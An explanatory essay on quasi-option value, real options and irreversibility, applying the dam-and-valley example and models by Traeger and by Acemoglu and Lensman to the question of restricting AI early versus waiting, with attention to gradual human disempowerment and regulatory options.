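# Quasi-Option Value and Acting Before the Capacity to Act Declines

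## Irreversible choices and the value of learning before making them

Quasi-option value, a concept from environmental economics, is the gain from being able to use later information, given that nobody takes the irreversible step now. Economists developed it in the 1970s for decisions such as felling a forest or flooding a valley, where a mistake is permanent and people will know more about the stakes in a few years. A parallel literature on investment, the theory of real options, applied the same reasoning to money that a firm cannot recover after spending it. A real option is the right, without the obligation, to make a costly commitment later, and a firm that invests today gives up that right.

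Both literatures bear on policy towards artificial intelligence (AI). AI may do lasting harm, but nobody knows how much, and evidence is still coming in. This seems to be a standard case for delaying commitment, though it is unclear whether the use of AI or the rules against it should wait. The standard case also leaves out the possibility that society's ability to intervene may shrink while it waits. Society can respond by restricting AI early, by waiting for evidence anyway, or by building up the means of intervention first. Each response draws on the same few concepts, which are easiest to learn from the example of a valley.

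### The valley and the dam

Suppose that a public authority is deciding whether to dam a river valley for electricity, which would permanently destroy the valley. The electricity would have value from the first day. The authority does not know what the valley is worth, but it will know more in a few years. Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) discussed a similar real case in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, describing a hydroelectric project in the Grand Canyon as the loss of a whole natural environment.

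Wild land may have value that nobody knows about when it is developed. In *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, Fisher and Krutilla (1983) describe a wild, perennial relative of corn found on a mountainside in a remote part of Mexico where development was due. Farmers in the United States have to replant ordinary corn every year on some 28 million hectares, at about $150 a hectare. A successful perennial hybrid could therefore save them something like $4 billion a year, though Fisher and Krutilla call this figure highly conjectural. A developer who had cleared the mountainside a few years earlier would have destroyed the plant without learning that it might be valuable.

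Cost-benefit analysts would ordinarily weight each possible result of the dam by its probability and recommend building if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. This test does not consider when to build. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about environmental costs will lower a project's net benefits in certain important cases, and that an efficient policy will then generally restrict the project somewhat. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result by considering a plan for a ring road through the public forests around Paris. He found that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages makes irreversible decisions more often than is optimal.

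Economists use the term "irreversibility effect" for the claim that the prospect of learning should make a decision-maker more reluctant to take an irreversible step now. The claim holds only under certain conditions, but an all-or-nothing choice like the dam meets them. It does not depend on risk aversion. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives the result with benefits measured in money and no adjustment for risk. Even a planner who doesn't mind risk does better to learn before deciding, if learning costs little.

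### Putting numbers on the wait

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, models the problem in two periods, using notation that separates several things earlier writers had conflated. Let x₁ and x₂ be the decisions in the first and second periods, with 0 for preserving the valley and 1 for damming it. A dam is permanent, so x₁ = 1 forces x₂ = 1, whereas x₁ = 0 leaves both choices open. Between the two periods, the authority learns whatever it did not know.

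In a numerical example, damming the valley immediately yields a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second period, it yields either a further 60 if the valley turns out to have been unremarkable or minus 50 if the flooded ecosystem turns out to have been precious, with equal probability. Building only in the second period yields the same 60 or minus 50, but not the initial 10. Preserving the valley yields 0 in both periods. For simplicity, benefits count equally in both periods.

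The value of preserving today depends on how far ahead the authority thinks. Traeger labels three degrees of foresight: n, where the authority treats the choice as now or never; p, where it recognizes that it can postpone; and l, where it also recognizes that it will learn.

| Present value | What the authority does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| V(1) | Dams now | 10 + ½ × 60 − ½ × 50 = 15 |
| Vⁿ(0) | Preserves now and for ever | 0 |
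| Vᵖ(0) | Preserves now, decides later on today's information | the larger of 0 and 5, so 5 |
| Vˡ(0) | Preserves now, decides later on what it has learned | ½ × 60 + ½ × 0 = 30 |

V(1) needs no letter because building the dam leaves nothing to decide later, so foresight doesn't change the dam's value. In the last row, the authority builds if the news is good but not if it is bad, so the minus 50 no longer appears.

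The concepts follow by subtraction. The expected-value test compares damming now with never damming:

NPV = V(1) − Vⁿ(0) = 15

NPV stands for net present value. It is positive, so under this test the authority builds. The simple option value is what the authority gains from being free to build later, even if it learns nothing in the meantime:

SOV = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0) = 5

And the quasi-option value is what learning adds, for an authority that has held off in the first period:

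QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0) = 25

Traeger's decision rule is to build now only if NPV exceeds QOV + SOV. QOV and SOV add up to Vˡ(0) − Vⁿ(0), the full value of waiting and learning before deciding, so comparing their sum with NPV is the same as comparing Vˡ(0) with V(1). Here the sum is 30 and NPV is 15, so the authority should wait, even though the dam comfortably passed the expected-value test.

All of the 25 comes from the bad case. Without new information, the authority would still build later, because 60 and minus 50 average out at plus 5. Learning lets it refuse to build in the bad case, which saves 50 half the time. Waiting also forgoes 10, so its net advantage is 15. The size of the gain in the good case does not affect this advantage. If the 60 were 600, damming now would be worth 285 and waiting 300, and the gap would still be 15, because an authority that waits also collects the 600. The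 probability of the bad case does affect the advantage, and waiting is better as long as that probability is above one in five.

Without the chance to learn, waiting is worth 5 and building is worth 15, so the authority should build now instead. Irreversibility alone is therefore no reason to wait. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis for environmental policy, states explicitly that delay gains nothing where ignorance cannot be resolved.

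The simple option value is the easiest of these quantities to forget. Suppose that damming now paid 22 at once instead of 10. The NPV would be 27, but waiting would still be worth more, at 30. An analyst who compared the NPV with only the quasi-option value of 25 would wrongly recommend building, because that comparison omits the simple option value of 5, which is the value of still being able to build the dam tomorrow after turning it down today.

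Impatience has the opposite effect. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing with equal chance, so its NPV is 1. He multiplies all second-period values by a discount factor β, which is below 1 because later benefits count for less. Waiting is worth 1.5β, of which β is simple option value and 0.5β is quasi-option value. Waiting is better only if β is greater than two thirds, so an investor who discounts the future more heavily should go ahead at once, even knowing that he would learn something by waiting.

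### Two option values that are easy to confuse

The real-options literature has a measure of its own, which Traeger calls the Dixit-Pindyck option value after the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, whose 1994 book brought the subject to a wide audience. It is the best that a decision-maker can do when free to wait and learn, minus the best that the same decision-maker can do when the choice is now or never:

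DPOV = max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vⁿ(0)}

For the dam this is 30 − 15 = 15, against a quasi-option value of 25. If a survey of the valley will report next year, its value to an official depends on whether the official can still build today. For an official who has already had to promise not to build this year, the position is worth 5 without the survey and 30 with it, so the survey is worth 25, which is the quasi-option value. An official who is still free to build would do so without the survey and get 15. With the survey, the same official would wait and expect 30, a gain of 15, which here equals the Dixit-Pindyck value. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, had already analysed how quasi-option value relates to the value of information in the whole decision. In Traeger's formulation, quasi-option value is the value of learning given that one has postponed,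 and the Dixit-Pindyck value is the net value of postponing given that one will learn.

Quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck value also behave differently as the case for acting now grows stronger. If the immediate payment from the dam rises to 30, the NPV is 35, more than the 30 from waiting, so the authority should build. The quasi-option value is still 25, because an official bound to wait would value the survey as much as before. The Dixit-Pindyck value drops to zero, because the right to postpone is worth nothing to someone who should not use it. A positive quasi-option value therefore does not prove that one should wait, but a positive Dixit-Pindyck value does. If the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero, one uses the expected-value test.

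Economists have confused the two. Fisher argued that they were formally equivalent, and Mensink and Requate corrected him in 2005. The OECD's formula for quasi-option value is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better choice now, developing or preserving. For the dam, this would give 15, the figure that Traeger assigns to Dixit and Pindyck. A number for "option value" in a policy document could come from either subtraction, so it is worth checking which one was used.

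Neither quantity is an additional benefit for an analyst to count alongside timber and tourism. An authority that already plans in sequence, and asks at each stage what it will know at the next, finds the best decision without calculating a quasi-option value. The concept is useful as a correction for people who would otherwise decide as if they had only one chance.

There are few estimates of how large the correction is in practice, and they disagree. The OECD chapter reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but quasi-option value mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. It also reports a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, which estimated the compensation residents would want for committing to the improvement now, without another year to learn what it was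 worth to them. This was more than 75 per cent of their average willingness to pay. The survey had only 158 respondents, so the figure is fragile, but it is interesting that the commitment residents hesitated to make would have protected the lake.

### Which step is the irreversible one?

Building the dam in the valley is irreversible, so preserving the valley is the cautious choice. At Clear Lake the clean-up was the irreversible step, because the money spent on it is a sunk cost, which nobody can recover if the decision later proves mistaken. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, described business investment in the same terms. Most of it is sunk, and most of it can be delayed to wait for news about prices and markets. The same argument applies to a government considering a regulation.

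Climate policy is the best-known case in which acting and waiting both have irreversible consequences. Opponents of early action say that science is advancing quickly and that money spent on cutting emissions will be unavailable for better uses. But warming continues during the delay, and some of its damage is permanent. The OECD chapter therefore counts two irreversibilities, unrecoverable costs and irreversible warming, and an analyst has to include both in the decision tree.

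AI presents the same ambiguity, which the dam's figures can illustrate. Suppose the irreversible step is deploying AI widely, for example throughout a country's public administration. Deployment saves 10 at once. Later it brings a further 60 if all goes well, or a loss of 50 if officials and citizens find that they have handed over something they cannot take back. Deployment has a positive expected value of 15, but waiting to learn is worth 30, so the government should hold AI back for now.

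Now suppose the irreversible step is a strict licensing law. It immediately prevents harm worth 10. Later it brings a further 60 if AI proves as dangerous as its critics fear, or a loss of 50 if AI proves harmless, because the country will have driven away an industry that will not return. The law's expected value is 15, so it passes the expected-value test, but waiting to learn is worth 30. The same arithmetic as before now gives the opposite advice, that the government should leave AI alone for now.

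The two arguments differ in what they count as "waiting". Someone who compares deployment to building the dam assumes that a restriction is easy to lift, and that a country which has held AI back can adopt it later having lost only time. If regulation is compared to the dam instead, the assumption is that a government will be as free to regulate after a few years of unrestricted AI as it is today. Either or both assumptions may be false. An appeal to "keeping our options open" therefore doesn't settle the question unless the speaker says which options would stay open, and for whom.

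In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) study pollution control, where the irreversible damage comes from doing nothing. They take the value of later information if the authority controls pollution today and subtract its value if the authority does not. If the difference is positive, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for control, and if it is negative, it weakens the case. They show that the sign cannot be determined without further facts about the system. They suspect that information will ordinarily be worth more after control, but leave that question to case studies.

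Two further points from Fisher and Hanemann carry over to AI. First, the relevant test of reversibility is whether undoing a choice could ever be worthwhile, not whether it is physically possible. Builders can turn a lakeside steel mill into a bowling alley, and a parliament can repeal any statute, but neither change would necessarily ever be worth making. Second, Fisher and Hanemann assume that information arrives through time or separate research, whatever the authority does, though they concede in a footnote that the balance shifts if the decision itself produces the information. Some harms of a technology may come to light only through learning by use, as people deploy it and see what happens. In that case, a restriction stops the flow of evidence that was the reason for waiting, which weakens the case for control.

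### Disempowerment and the capacity to act

The question is pressing for AI because of gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture as AI replaces people step by step, without a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that these systems serve human interests for two reasons: people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems need human work and thought to run. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending comes to about 70 per cent of GDP. If AI does the work, these systems no longer depend on people. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for instance, has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Losses in one system spread to the others, because companies that grow rich on AI can spend the money on influencing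 law and opinion. All this could happen without any single step looking like a disaster, and while the economy is booming. Kulveit and colleagues argue from these incentives that the loss could become "effectively irreversible", a claim that needs evidence of its own.

Society's capacity to act is its practical ability to restrict, redirect or reverse the use of AI. It requires the legal authority to order a change, knowledge of where AI is in use and what it does there, the expertise to judge a remedy, a technical way to withdraw a system without bringing down the service that depends on it, and political leverage over those who do not want the change. These can fail separately. For example, a ministry may keep all its legal powers long after the last official who could run the benefits office without AI has retired. Several of the mechanisms that Kulveit and colleagues describe weaken political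 leverage in particular. Strikes lose force when employers can use AI instead of workers, and boycotts lose force when households command a smaller share of resources.

The two-period model takes this capacity for granted. An authority that sets x₁ = 0 can still choose either value of x₂ in the second period, whatever has happened in between. In the licensing law example, waiting was worth 30 because the government could still pass the law if AI turned out to be dangerous. If the government can no longer enforce such a law by the time the evidence arrives, waiting is worth 0 and passing the law today is worth 15, even though the evidence is as good as before. The plain expected-value test gives the right answer only when the choice is now or never, as it is here, and it favours acting at once.

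Fisher and Hanemann wrote that information is worthless to a policymaker who "lacks freedom of action". They used "critical period" for a time after which, if the authority has still not controlled a lake's pollution, control can never again be worthwhile, whatever anyone then learns. In their model, the lake changes but the authority keeps its power to act. With AI, the authority itself may be weakened, so that nobody is able to intervene even though intervention would still be well worthwhile. The evidence that would justify intervening may take years to collect, and in those same years offices, firms and voters could come to depend on the systems in question. The standard advice to wait and learn depends on being able to use what one has learned, and waiting may remove that ability.

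## The case for restricting AI early

Supporters of early restriction want governments to limit the use of AI while they still can, and to relax the limits as evidence of safety comes in. Their best arguments come from two works. Kulveit and colleagues explain why people who lost influence to AI would struggle to regain it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which choices cannot always be undone, and find that a powerful but risky technology should be adopted slowly.

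### Why people would struggle to win influence back

Kulveit and colleagues think AI would remove what let people recover from terrible governments in the past, so people might not recover from a bad transition to AI. Every earlier regime, however cruel, needed people to do its work. This left people with some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. A state or an economy that ran on AI could neglect those needs and carry on.

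Security forces are the clearest example. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and if a government badly mistreats the population they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Even totalitarian governments have to worry about this. If AI does the surveillance and autonomous weapons do the fighting, nobody is left to refuse orders and the government may be able to stop a protest before it forms, so people would no longer have revolution as a last resort.

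States that live on oil revenue give some idea of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. They hardly tax their citizens, who take less part in politics as a result, and the rulers can use the revenue to keep the elite and the army loyal. A state living on AI profits could need its citizens even less, because an oil state still needs human soldiers and clerks. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. People might need another AI system to review the advice.

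Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful ideologies have always depended on human followers, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology circulating without human followers. People also need time to learn to resist new kinds of manipulation, as they did with spam and online propaganda, and AI may produce new kinds faster than people can learn to resist them.

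The skills needed to reverse automation may disappear early. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in training for work they think AI will soon do. A hospital that wanted to return to human radiologists, for example, might find that few people had entered the profession in the previous ten years.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that we could count on some of these levers to survive and restore the others, for example that voters could protect workers or a strong public culture could restrain the state. One part of society can influence another for harm as readily as for good. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Using one lever to make up for the loss of another may also weaken the first. Suppose that AI takes most jobs, and the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People then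 have money to live on, but the state no longer depends on them for revenue and they depend on the state for their living, so they have less political leverage than before.

Kulveit and colleagues don't quantify this, but a simple example shows why it matters. Suppose that people have four levers (their labour, their votes, the state's need for their taxes, and culture) and that each has an even chance of surviving. The chance that at least one survives is 94 per cent if the levers fail independently, but 50 per cent if they all survive or all fail together. Someone who assesses each lever separately will therefore overestimate society's capacity to act.

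Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene. They suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own or do alone, and taxes on AI revenue. But they acknowledge that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it, and that a country that restricts AI on its own may fall behind countries whose people have already lost influence. They therefore expect restrictions to serve mostly as stopgaps. This still supports acting early, because a stopgap has to be in place before the loss it is meant to delay.

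### A model of slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology, O, or a new one, N, whose quality grows faster. N may turn out to have very harmful uses. They call this a disaster, and it could be anything from disinformation that damages democracy to mass unemployment. Sectors using N when the disaster comes suffer damage for as long as they keep using it, and only some of them will be able to go back to O. Secondary schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

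The model needs only a few quantities, which take the following values in the numerical example:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Qₒ, Qₙ | Quality of the old and the new technology | Equal at the start |
| gₒ, gₙ | Yearly growth in quality | 2% for O; 2.6% or 3.8% for N |
| ρ | Discount rate | 4% |
| α | How well N suits the sector | 1 |
| δ | Size of the yearly damage after a disaster; the damage is δQₙ | Spread evenly from 1 to 5 |
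| μ | Belief that a disaster will ever come | 20% at the start |
| λ | Yearly rate at which it arrives, if it is coming | 5%, an average wait of 20 years |
| η | Chance that a sector cannot switch back | 50% |

Damage is proportional to Qₙ because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. For example, an AI system that writes better prose also writes better disinformation. When α = 1, a sector's output under N is Qₙ, so δ = 3 means the damage is worth three times what the sector produces.

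Society learns by watching the calendar. If a disaster is coming, it has roughly a 5 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, so each quiet year is some evidence that it is not coming at all. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives the speed at which belief falls:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the example, belief in a disaster falls from 20 per cent to 13 per cent after ten quiet years, 8 per cent after twenty and 3 per cent after forty.

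Now consider a planner who cares about the whole of society and is neutral towards risk. In the main version of the model, damage is at least as large as the output of N, so after a disaster the planner would want every sector to return to O. Before the disaster, the planner should use N in a sector only if

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the sector's yearly gain from using the better technology, and the right side is what it risks by doing so. The chance that a disaster arrives this year is μλ, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The brackets contain the yearly loss from being stuck, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which damage exceeds output. These losses continue for ever, and dividing by ρ − g converts the endless growing stream into its value today.

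The entire right side depends on η, so the planner is cautious only because a sector might get stuck with N. If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero and the planner would adopt N everywhere as soon as it was better than O, however likely the disaster.

In a sector where the damage would be twice the sector's output and N grows at 2.6 per cent, N is 13 per cent more productive than O after 20 years. Adopting N would then gain 0.13 of O's yearly output, but the expected loss is 0.27, so the sector should wait. After 30 years, the gain has risen to 0.20, while the expected loss has fallen to 0.18 because society is less worried, so the sector should adopt N.

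Sectors with less potential damage reach this point sooner, so they adopt N first. Society then benefits from N in the safer sectors while the dangerous ones keep the old technology, and if the disaster comes, only a few sectors are stuck with N. Adoption later speeds up because expected damage is the believed probability of disaster multiplied by the size of the damage. When that probability halves, a sector with roughly twice as much at stake becomes acceptable, so a fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent admits many more sectors than a fall from 20 per cent to 19 per cent.

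Acemoglu and Lensman report that full adoption takes about 40 years if N grows at 2.6 per cent and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 per cent. Their formula gives the following path in between, provided that no disaster occurs:

| Year | Belief in a disaster | Sectors using N, growth 2.6% | Sectors using N, growth 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
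| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

The model's most surprising result, shown in the last two columns, is that from about year 22 the planner should use the faster technology in fewer sectors than the slower one, even though the faster one is more productive. The planner should still start using the faster technology earlier, because it becomes clearly better than O sooner.

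One reason to restrict AI early is that damage grows along with the technology. If a sector is stuck with net damage of 1 this year, the total loss in today's value is 71 if N grows at 2.6 per cent and 500 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. The other reason is that when growth is high, most of the technology's value lies far in the future, so postponing adoption by a few years sacrifices only a small part of the total. As N's growth rate, gₙ, approaches the discount rate, optimal adoption falls to zero.

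This result holds only if the damage exceeds everything the new technology produces. For sectors where the damage is smaller than output, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth instead justifies faster adoption. They add that if the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance of large damage lengthens the optimal delay.

The result also depends on a stuck sector staying stuck permanently. If it could get free after 20 years, the losses of 71 and 500 would shrink to about 17 and 20, and most of the difference between slow and fast growth would disappear. The argument that rapid progress calls for more caution is therefore only as strong as the claim that the harm is permanent. Kulveit and colleagues try to establish that claim for the loss of human influence, so the two works depend on each other more than they might seem to.

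The figures of 40 and 60 years are much less secure than the general pattern. Acemoglu and Lensman took the growth rates from a forecast that AI and other automation would add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to growth in the United States. They could not have used the top of that range, because N would then grow faster than the discount rate and have infinite value. They set the 20 per cent at double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser disasters as well. They simply chose the 50 per cent chance of being stuck, and they acknowledge huge uncertainty about all the parameters.

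The schedule also depends on how much better N is than O at the start. In the example, N is no better at first, so society loses almost nothing by waiting in the early years. If N began 50 per cent better and grew at 2.6 per cent, then under the same formula 12 per cent of sectors would adopt at once and all of them within 29 years. Adoption would still be gradual, but people who see large benefits from AI today have a reason to want a shorter schedule.

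### From the ideal path to a restriction

The case for slow adoption justifies regulation only if firms would otherwise move too fast. Acemoglu and Lensman expect that they would, because a firm bears only part of the damage it causes. In their example, a firm's own damage is the square root of society's, so in the most dangerous sector, where society's damage is 5, a firm bears a little over 2. Firms then finish adopting in around year 30 rather than 43 under slow growth, and in around year 40 rather than 59 under fast growth.

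Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Social media companies might profit from AI-made disinformation while democracy suffers, so a sector that ought to adopt last could be among the first. A single tax on all use of the technology cannot correct this, because the firms that stand to lose the least themselves will still adopt first. A separate tax for each sector could correct it, but regulators would need to know a great deal about each sector.

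Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a simpler rule, called a regulatory sandbox. Sectors with potential damage below some threshold may use N freely, and the others must wait until a set date. They prove that some rule of this kind is better than leaving firms alone whenever firms bear less than the full damage. This is probably the best version of the case for early restriction. Governments would, for example, keep AI out of policing and the courts for a period while shops and warehouses used it, and the ban would lapse if nothing went wrong.

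Like Fisher and Hanemann, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns as time passes, whatever it does, so a ban does not reduce what it learns. They think this is reasonable because many misuses can come to light without widespread adoption, but they accept that early use may teach society something. The economist Joshua Gans has challenged them on this point. They also hold η constant, so in their model a sector that has used N for thirty years is no more likely to be stuck than one that adopted it last month. In reality, dependence may deepen with use, and η may rise.

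The model is also difficult to apply to gradual disempowerment. In the model, belief in a disaster falls because a disaster would be noticed, and nobody has noticed one. Gradual disempowerment might involve no such event, so quiet years would be poor evidence of safety. If belief stayed at 20 per cent, only about 1 per cent of sectors should be using the slower-growing technology after 40 years, instead of 78 per cent. A supporter of early restriction could take this as a reason for even more caution, but it also means that the ban might never lapse, because no amount of waiting would show that AI was safe. An early restriction therefore needs a way to detect slow harm and an end date.

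### Is every choice irreversible?

A critic may reply that restriction also does permanent harm. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. If regulators hold back an AI system that detects cancer, some patients who would have lived will die, and lifting the restriction later will not help them. A rule against irreversible harm would then forbid both using the system and banning it.

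Sunstein, an American legal scholar, wanted to make precaution more exact, not to dismiss it. He had already proposed an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) argues that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should buy an "option" to prevent it later, provided the option is worth its price. Sunstein also distinguished two senses of irreversibility. Economists mean a loss of flexibility, while others mean the loss of something unique and irreplaceable. A patient's death is irreversible in the second sense, and gradual disempowerment might be irreversible in both.

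Environmentalists have an answer to the claim that both sides of a choice are equally risky. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, which responds to a newspaper editorial and not to Sunstein, gives the example of saving energy instead of drilling offshore oil wells. Drilling risks catastrophic and irreversible harm, while saving energy carries no appreciable risk. The example doesn't settle the matter for AI, because restricting AI might mean giving up a great deal. But it shows that two choices can both involve permanent losses and still be very unequal.

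A better reply is to compare how each loss affects later decisions. When a government delays an AI system by a year, it loses that year's benefits but can reconsider the following year. In the adoption condition above, this loss is the left side, counted once for each year of delay. If society gets stuck because it has lost its capacity to act, it loses everything in the brackets, along with every later chance to correct mistakes, including those that nobody has yet discovered.

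This reply works only for restrictions that governments can lift. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes precaution as paying a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while new information arrives. A law that permanently drove an industry abroad would impose the premium without preserving the flexibility, so supporters of early restriction have to show that their measure is easier to undo than the deployment it prevents.

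### Would people let it happen?

The case also assumes that people would not stop the process once they saw where it led. The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this implausible. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback loops that make matters worse. In his view, they treat technology as the driving force and people as onlookers, although disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organized resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America went on strike partly over the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than the machine-breakers were.

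Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ between countries, because the European Union has stronger labour protection and stricter AI law than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy. He suggests that fear of powerful AI might provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development before the technology arrives, a turning point he calls a "social singularity". If he is right, a warning about disempowerment could help to prevent it.

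A related complaint is that the argument needs separate evidence for each of its steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists four: people hand consequential decisions to AI, they lose meaningful influence, they lose any realistic means of recovering it, and the loss becomes permanent. Even many examples of the first step do not establish the others, because people who delegate a great deal may still hold the right to decide, have something to replace the AI with, and keep institutions that can revise the arrangement.

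Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to supply the missing steps for a world that already has artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises while neglecting slow, structural dangers. In Sahoo's account, AI systems worsen this habit by selecting information that holds attention. Each crisis takes money and analysts away from long-term work, and the best forecasters leave because crises keep interrupting them. Once expertise falls below a certain level, no institution is willing to pay to rebuild it. The values built into the AI systems then stay fixed while people's own values change, and nobody has the skill left to challenge them.

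In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity reaches the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Measures such as registers for contesting AI decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it, partly because they need the same expertise that is disappearing. If this were right, safeguards would have to come early to be useful. But the simulation assumes, rather than shows, that the mechanisms Sahoo describes exist and reinforce one another. It is also open to Jedlička's complaint against Kulveit and colleagues about one-way feedback. Its timelines are not forecasts that a government could plan around.

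The best answer to Jedlička is that resistance needs leverage, which people stand to lose. Screenwriters can win a strike only while studios need their scripts. Jedlička himself says that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect, and he does not think current protests are large enough to stop the spread of AI. He also expects a bloc of firms and workers whose livelihoods depend on AI to defend it, and he accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the order it attacks. He warns against assuming that humanity will be lucky again because it has been lucky so far. If people can resist now but may not be able to later, the history of resistance is a reason to do so soon.

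Even so, his critique seriously weakens the strongest version of the claim. Kulveit and colleagues write of a disempowerment that would be "global and permanent", but nobody has shown that every country would follow the same path or that no recovery would ever succeed. Permanent disempowerment is therefore possible, but its probability is unknown. That possibility can still justify early restriction, because the planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model delays adoption without being sure of getting stuck, but the probability affects how long the restriction should last. With the slower-growing technology and a 50 per cent chance of being stuck, adoption should begin after about 18 years and finish after about 43. If the chance is only 10 per cent, it should begin after about 6 years and finish after about 22. A sceptic who thinks that society would usually recover should therefore still accept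 some delay in the most dangerous sectors, though roughly half as much as a pessimist would want.

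## The case for waiting before regulating

The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model can hold a technology back and release it later, losing only the output it would have produced in the meantime. A real government has to draft a law, pay people to enforce it and make firms spend money on complying, and nobody recovers much of this money if the law proves mistaken. Supporters of waiting therefore treat regulation itself as the costly commitment. They want governments to keep the power to regulate but not use it until they know what problem they are solving.

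### Authority held in reserve

Rinehart (2025) makes this argument in terms of real options in *The Value of Waiting*. He writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He sees the "pacing problem", the growing gap between fast technology and slow law, as a reason for legislators to wait, though most people take it as a reason to hurry. Regulators, like firms, can act now or hold their authority in reserve until they know more, which Rinehart calls a "regulatory real option". A full accounting of a law's costs would include the value of any such option the law uses up.

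Existing law still applies to AI during such a wait. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, besides consumer protection law, the power to recall products and a growing number of court cases. In a longer article, *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists* (Rinehart, 2025), he cites the Justice Department's case against Meta over bias in housing advertisements and the Federal Trade Commission's settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over an unfair algorithm as confirmation that anti-discrimination law covers AI systems. The attorney general of Massachusetts announced in an advisory that the state's existing powers extended to AI. The count of 500 is weaker evidence than the cases, because it includes nonbinding guidance and a large number of documents can still leave gaps.

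The other half of the argument is that a legislator who writes a targeted rule has to know what goes wrong, where, and who could prevent it. Rinehart's main examples are two bills that Texas and Virginia were considering in early 2025. The Texas bill would have put duties on developers, distributors and users of AI systems whatever their size, and created a council that could issue binding rules on "ethical" AI. Companies would also have had to write risk reports and impact assessments and update them whenever a system changed substantially, which for the most advanced language models happens almost monthly. Rinehart objects that the drafters were regulating hypothetical harms in broad terms while the courts were still working out how existing law applied to real ones.

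Legislators have misjudged AI before. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, note that the European Union's first draft of its AI Act, from 2021, ran to more than 100 pages but never used the words "large language model", "transformer" or "generative". Its drafters worried mainly about discrimination and state surveillance, but by 2024 language models had become the main regulatory concern. A rule can also work against its own purpose. Bryan and Teodoridis cite growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to interpret and to align with what users want. If so, a cap on model size, meant as a safety measure, would hold back safer systems. Restriction may also reduce the supply of evidence. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that the case for faster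 adoption is generally stronger if regulators learn about harms from real-world use.

Few of these writers want governments to do nothing. Rinehart wants legislators to address actual harms, close gaps in existing statutes and avoid handing the work to a new agency. He approvingly quotes a proposal that Virginia run programmes against AI fraud and require labels on AI-generated content. Bryan and Teodoridis prefer liability, which makes a firm pay for harm after it occurs, and would restrict AI in advance only where a harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable. Liability works well when regulators know little, because the firm, which knows its product better, has to judge the risk. But it is a poor remedy for harm too large or diffuse for any firm to pay for.

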